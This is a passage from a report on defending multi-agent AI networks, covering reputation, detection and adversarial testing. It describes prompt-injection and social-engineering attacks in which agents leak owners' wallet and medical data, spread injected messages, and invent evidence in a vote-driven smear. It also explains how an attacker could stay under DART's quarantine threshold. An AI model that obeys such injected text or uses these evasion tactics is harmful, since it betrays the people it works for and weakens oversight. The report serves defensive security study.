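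The scanner in Hermes Agent, a separate platform, offered less protection. It checks new add-ons against more than 65 rules, and it blocked the original attack every time. But when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the attack to pass the scanner, the new version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials.

### Restoring agents and hearing appeals

Restarting Harbour may not remove the malicious instruction. In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times each, and every agent still had the instruction at the end. Harbour's operator should instead rebuild it from a copy made before the infection, replace any passwords it held and check its saved memories. The operator must also fix whatever let the instruction in, because a clean copy with the same weakness will follow the instructions in the next malicious invoice.

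The directory should also check the agents that have received Harbour's output since the invoice arrived, because they may be infected even if they appear normal. Restored agents can return in stages, first handling test jobs, then real jobs with tight permissions, and finally their full workload.

Who can order these measures depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, environments where several organisations accept common rules, and open networks with no central authority. A single organisation can stop any of its agents. Under common rules, members can agree in advance when a directory may suspend an agent. In an open network, the directory can delist Harbour and clients can refuse its messages, but only the brokerage can switch Harbour off.

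Members who agree to quarantine also need a way to appeal. Suppose a detector flags Newbury because it contacted 30 new addresses after winning its first large client. The directory should tell Newbury's operator which actions caused the alarm, and the quarantine should end automatically after a short period unless someone confirms the evidence. A person, or at least a detector that works differently, should hear the appeal, because the model that made the decision may repeat its mistake.

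A competitor could deliberately cause such an alarm by sending Newbury invoices full of text that resembles an attack, or by hiring it for jobs that require unusual connections. INFA-Guard is more likely to flag agents whose neighbours appear compromised, so a competitor could also have one of its own agents contact Newbury and then misbehave openly. The attackers in Zhou and colleagues' tests tried to spread false information, not to frame an honest agent, so the results don't show how well the detector would resist framing.

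The directory can make framing harder by judging agents on what they send rather than what they receive. Receiving a malicious invoice would justify a closer look at Newbury, but sending a client's files to an unapproved address would justify isolating it. The directory should also record who triggered each alarm. If several of a competitor's jobs triggered alarms about different rivals, and all the alarms proved false, the directory should investigate the competitor.

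### Groups whose members each look harmless

All of these methods look for a suspicious agent, but an attacker can split the work among so many agents that none of them looks suspicious. Suppose 1,000 agents each contact Harbour about a different company, asking whether Harbour represents it. Each question is reasonable, but together the answers reveal Harbour's client list.

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. Between 10 and 10,000 simulated identities each made three requests to a fictional city service. The detectors saw the requests and responses but not which identities were working together. The identities followed fixed scripts and did not use language models, so the study tests detection of scripted traffic patterns, not of tactics that AI agents might devise.

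The researchers trained the detectors on harmless traffic and two attack patterns, then tested them on those patterns and five new ones, including slower requests, attackers hidden among ordinary users, and attackers that mixed in popular requests.

| Method | Known patterns detected | New patterns detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare traffic with statistical profiles of harmless use and known attacks | 100% | 3% | 0% |
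| Score how systematically the group explores the service | 94% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Add up evidence of an attack over time | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Add up a combination of several signals over time | 49% | 21.5% | 0.6% |

The first method would look perfect in a test that used only familiar attacks. It also raised no false alarms in 160 harmless runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a true false-alarm rate of almost 2%.

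The third and fourth methods keep a running total of weak evidence, which rises when traffic resembles an attack and falls towards zero when it doesn't. If an alarm requires a total of 5 and each batch of requests adds 0.4, the thirteenth batch triggers it by bringing the total to 5.2, although no single batch would do so alone. This helps most against large groups. The combined version detected 86% of attacks by 10,000 identities and 31% of those by 1,000, but was ineffective against groups of 10 or 100.

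Analyzing relationships within the group did not help detection in this study. The researchers built a graph of which identities requested which information, and removing the graph from a combined detector that kept no running total raised detection from 8% to 29%. Graphs were more useful to INFA-Guard, which could read the messages between agents, while the city service saw only the requests it received.

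No detector can succeed if the attackers' traffic exactly matches that of ordinary users. When attacks and harmless use are equally common, the best possible accuracy is

½ × (1 + D)

where D measures how much the two patterns of traffic differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If D is 0.2, the best detector is right 60% of the time. If D is 0, it does no better than a coin toss.

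Tavakkoli and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with stricter authorisation or limits on what a service reveals. Harbour could refuse to say whether it represents a company unless the questioner proves that it acts for that company. The 1,000 agents would then learn nothing, even if Harbour never discovered that they were working together.

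## Testing the defences under attack

In the simulated city service, the detector that caught every familiar attack missed nearly all the new ones. When choosing between defences, a directory's operators should therefore test them against an attacker who can change tactics, and measure how much each defence burdens honest agents.

### Specifying the attacker

Before the test starts, the tester decides how much money the attacker has, how much it knows and what share of the network it controls. Few defences survive an attacker with an unlimited budget, so a claim that a score resists manipulation means little unless it states how much manipulating the score would cost. Ramji and colleagues calculated this cost for their payment-based ratings.

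An attacker can use the same resources in several ways, and the tester should try as many as possible. Xia and Wang gave their attacker up to 24 perfect results on easy note-taking tasks, which it used to win phone tasks it could not do. It succeeded with one agent that held all 24 results, with a new identity that held only eight, and with the 24 split among as many as six identities. It failed when its agent had also attempted some phone tasks, because its poor results on them counted against it, and a tester who had tried only this version would have thought the scores were safe.

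*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* assumes that the attacker knows the system's rules. This assumption, known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle, suits a directory that publishes its formula. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025), attackers could also see the scores that the defence was giving to nearby agents, and they mixed right and wrong answers to avoid standing out. The defence still identified malicious agents in 81% to 82% of cases on average. But it flags agents whose scores differ from the majority's, so it would probably fail if most agents were attackers.

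The tester should raise the attacker's share of the network until the defence fails. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, Cairn's scores were, on average, within 0.02 of faulty agents' true success rates. But a test that stopped at 10% lying agents would not have shown the collapse that occurs when they approach a majority.

The attacker also needs several attempts. After each one, it should learn which of its agents the defence caught, then try something else with the money it has left. Lee and Tiwari, for example, found the weakness in their marked messages only after they adapted the attack. *Adversary-as-Agents* (2026) automates this adaptation for wireless networks, evolving attackers with a limited budget alongside devices that weight their neighbours' reports by reputation and discard the most extreme ones. Testers of AI agents could have a language model devise the new tactics,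 although people may find some that the model misses.

### Measuring what a defence is worth

A detection rate doesn't measure how quickly a defence acts or how many honest agents it stops. Suppose a directory tests three defences for a month on a network of 980 honest agents and 20 thieves. Each thief does five jobs a day and steals $400 on each. Clients take two weeks to notice, so without a defence the thieves take $560,000. Stopping an honest agent costs it and its clients $750 a day.

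- A slow detector catches 19 thieves, but only after 12 days on average. It also quarantines 20 honest agents for a week each.
- A fast detector catches 12 thieves after one day and quarantines five honest agents for a week each.
- A rule of dealing only with verified operators keeps out ten thieves from the start, and also ten honest agents whose operators lack the right papers.

| Defence | Thieves stopped | Theft prevented | Honest work lost | Net benefit |
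|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Slow detector | 19 of 20 | $76,000 | $105,000 | −$29,000 |
| Fast detector | 12 of 20 | $312,000 | $26,250 | $285,750 |
| Verified operators only | 10 of 20 | $280,000 | $225,000 | $55,000 |

The slow detector has by far the best detection rate, but the network would be better off without it. Even the simple rule does better overall. However, if each theft were worth $5,000, the slow detector would come out $845,000 ahead, so a test should use losses typical of the market it is meant to protect.

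Xia and Wang's detector, whose perfect flags triggered no action, is an extreme case of the same problem.

The tester should also work out how much the attacker earns. Thieves keep what they took before the detector caught them, so each identity brings in an average of $24,200 against the slow detector and $12,400 against the fast one. If a new identity costs less than that, a thief will come back. The test has to run long enough for thieves to return, or it will count every capture of the same thief as a success for the defence.

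The tester can also measure recovery time, from the first theft until honest agents complete as much work as they did before the attack. Recovery time should include the time it takes to release agents that the defence quarantined by mistake.

### Microsoft's attacks on its own network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes test attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent worked for a human and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated it every few minutes, and it could post on a forum, send private messages, schedule meetings, make payments and trade in a marketplace. The agents had been interacting for weeks before the tests.

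The platform already had some defences. Agents voted on one another's posts and comments, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts and could use their tools only a limited number of times.

The researchers found four kinds of failure. In the first, a single message got an agent to send its owner's private wallet data to the attacker and pass the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The owners had to pay for the more than 100 model calls it used.

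In the second, the attacker told another agent to act as the target's "onboarding buddy" and never contacted the target itself. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the target disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The target could not have traced the request to the attacker, because the intermediary had rewritten it.

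The third attack exploited agents that tried to be careful. Three fake accounts with official-sounding names contacted an agent about an invented audit, and each said the other two could confirm it. Many agents complied. One handed over a summary of its private conversations with five others, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some refused, including one that replied that several accounts supporting the same claim did not prove their authority.

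The fourth attack was a smear campaign that used the reputation system. The attacker persuaded one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. The agent that had posted the claim wrote 108 of the comments. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

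Since votes determined reputation, this episode would have raised the standing of the agent that spread the lie and lowered that of the agent that challenged it. With enough downvotes, the challenger could have lost some of its tools. Microsoft Research does not report what happened to the accused agent's score. Counting each agent only once would have reduced the 299 comments to 42 opinions, but fewer than 42 were independent, because the agents were responding to one another's claims. The attacker risked none of its own reputation, and nothing in the thread implicated it.

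A few agents also developed defences that nobody had asked for. One began to post regular warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions were only to protect its owner's private data. Another turned a discussion of the attacks into a manifesto on privacy, which became a top post. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers do not give refusal rates before and after the manifesto or compare agents that had read it with agents that had not. The manifesto also spread much as the smear did, through votes and repetition, so a network that relies on popular warnings may adopt false ones as readily as true ones.

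The exercise is also limited because it consists of case studies, and for most attacks there is no count of failed attempts. The self-spreading message reached everyone in a group of only six. The tests included no comparison network without the reputation system, so they cannot show whether voting reduced harm overall. They do show that these failures can happen on a platform with votes, posting delays and tool limits.

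### What Moltbook's upvotes measured

The attacks on Moltbook were not part of a planned test. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts, covering 28 January to 13 February 2026. A language model classified 18.28% of the posts as harmful. These included posts it labelled manipulative (12.9% of all posts), toxic (3.7%) and malicious, such as scams or attempts to steal passwords (1.5%).

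The 1.5% is the most reliable of these figures, because a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts the model marked as malicious. Human reviewers also checked about 400 posts from all categories and disagreed with the model most often about manipulation. That category makes up 70% of the harmful posts, so the 18% total could be quite inaccurate.

A few accounts can also dominate such totals. On 31 January, two accounts, probably run by one operator, published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in one minute. Moltbook did not yet require agents to pass a verification test. Some of the posts contained fake system commands meant to make other agents upvote posts and follow accounts. Votes obtained this way come from genuine agents with their own owners and histories, so a filter for fake identities would not remove them.

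10a Labs measured how much harmful content agents could encounter, but not how many agents obeyed it. The researchers also could not separate posts by agents from posts that humans had sent through agents' accounts.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied how the community responded to attacks. They searched an archive of nine days of activity, which contained 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents, for text patterns typical of attacks. Attack posts had an average score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for other posts, and received about twice as many comments.

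The sixfold difference in scores depends on very few posts. Together with the paper's other averages, it implies about 5,600 attack posts with a combined score of about 1.7 million. Zhang and colleagues describe all four of the site's top posts as social engineering, and each scored between 586,000 and 731,000. The combined score can include at most two of them. If it includes two, the remaining attack posts averaged between about 50 and 80, near the average for ordinary posts. A comparison of medians would have shown whether the typical attack was popular.

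Those four scores are themselves suspicious. The highest is 27 times the number of agents in the archive, so most of it must have come from silent accounts or repeated votes. Another post at the time described a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the responses to attack posts by keyword. They classified 17.0% as philosophical discussion, 4.9% as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, meaning that the agent warned others or reported the post. The other 70% or so fit none of these groups. An agent that recognises an attack may ignore it, so the low defensive share doesn't mean that the other agents fell for the attacks. A compliant reply also doesn't prove that the agent carried out the post's instructions.

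Upvotes give a directory poor evidence of an agent's trustworthiness, because they are free and a voter need not have dealt with the agent. At least 13.7% of the agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts. Some crude spam still scored poorly. One group of 136 accounts published the same post 2,411 times, and those posts averaged only 1.3. Upvotes might help a directory decide which reviews to display first, but they should not affect whether the importer sends its files to Foxglove.

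### What simulations and live platforms each leave out

A simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time. *BazaarBench* (2026) runs a market in which 100 agents buy and sell goods for their users over 30 simulated days. The researchers then replace the model behind 20 of the agents and continue from a saved state, with everyone's stock and history unchanged. The platform keeps a complete record of each item's owner and real condition, which nobody has for a live market. The researchers can therefore connect an agent's safety failures to the transactions those failures affected.

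*Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation built by Microsoft Research, tested how well different models resist fake reviews, fake awards and prompt injection. Some resisted every attack, while others sent all their payments to the attackers. In 80% to 100% of cases, the buyer's agent accepted the first offer it received, so speed gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. If the importer's agent behaves this way, reputation scores will help only if the directory uses them to remove bad agents before they can make an offer. With almost every model, buyers also got less value from their purchases when the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, because their agents still contacted few businesses.

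But a simulated attacker tries only the attacks that its designer thought of or its model generates. Simulated clients, unlike the importer, often learn at once whether the work was good. Simulations also tend to leave out the people behind the agents, who can notice a theft, complain to a bank or switch an agent off.

Live platforms show which targets attackers choose when real rewards are at stake. For example, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that suspected Sybil ratings in ERC-8004 on Ethereum inflated scores mainly for agents that offered a service. Among such agents that also had other ratings, removing the suspected ratings lowered scores by a median of 15.9 points. However, statistics from live platforms omit attacks that nobody noticed. Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors argue that some coordination between agents may look exactly like harmless traffic, even to an observer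 who can read every message.

Causes are also hard to separate. Moltbook added its verification test during the period that 10a Labs studied, while the site was growing rapidly and attracting press coverage. If harmful posts had become less common, researchers could not have told which change was responsible.

Microsoft's exercise avoided part of this problem by planting its own attackers in a live network. A tester could go further and copy such a network, including the agents' memories and reputations, into two isolated environments, then introduce the same attacker into both with the defence active in only one. The copies would behave slightly differently by chance, so the tester would need to repeat the comparison several times.

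### Testing several defences together

No published test seems to have run reputation, peer reports and detection together against an attacker that adapts. *DART* (2026) comes closest, but it does not collect reports from other agents. It assigns tasks to agents based on their skills, reputation and workload, checks each result, and quarantines agents whose recent work looks suspicious.

After each task, DART computes an anomaly score from 0 to 1. Failure adds 0.30, and poor quality and failed verification can each add as much as 0.25. Lateness and a poor match between the agent and the task can each add 0.10. If an agent's average score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65, DART quarantines the agent permanently.

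In the test, 19 honest agents shared the work with three malicious ones that behaved well until round 30. One then corrupted all of its work, one corrupted 70% and one 60%. DART quarantined them after 2, 11 and 20 rounds, and quarantined no honest agents. Task success fell from 100% to 87.6% during the attack, then recovered to 99.8%. The 87.6% figure covers rounds 30 to 64, although the last attacker was gone by round 50, so success was probably closer to 80% while attackers were still active.

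These attackers did not know the threshold, and one that did could have avoided quarantine. Under the published weights, a corrupted task delivered on time scores at most about 0.81. Four corrupted tasks out of five give an average of about 0.66, enough for quarantine, but three out of five give only about 0.50. The attacker that corrupted 60% of its work must have happened to corrupt at least four tasks in a run of five. If it had corrupted exactly three tasks in every five, repeating the same order, DART would never have quarantined it.

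Lowering the threshold would not solve this. At 0.35, DART wrongly quarantined 13.2% of honest agents in a separate simulation, and an attacker could still corrupt two tasks in five. The paper states that its tests did not include attackers who adjust to the threshold.

Reputation contributed little to the result. If skills, reputation and workload have equal weight, DART's formula gives an agent with a reputation of zero more than 70% as much work as an otherwise identical agent with a perfect reputation. In the first 50 rounds, the attackers received 12.4% of all tasks, about what they would have received at random. The attack also barely tested betrayal, because the agent that corrupted everything had a reputation of 0.50 when it began, the same as a newcomer's.

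DART also reports no run with the same attackers on an undefended network, so the harm it prevented is unknown. It did compare versions of the system using only the honest agents. Adding anomaly detection raised their success rate from 91.6% to 93.3%, but the results varied by more than that between runs.

A fuller test would switch reputation, reporting and detection on and off separately, and give an attacker the same budget and several attempts against each of the eight combinations. The combinations matter because one defence can undermine another, as blocking low-rated agents undermined detection in Cairn. If the directory quarantined agents after a certain number of complaints, reporting could also let a smear campaign like the one on Microsoft's platform shut down Newbury. The attacker should therefore be able to file false reports as well as steal.
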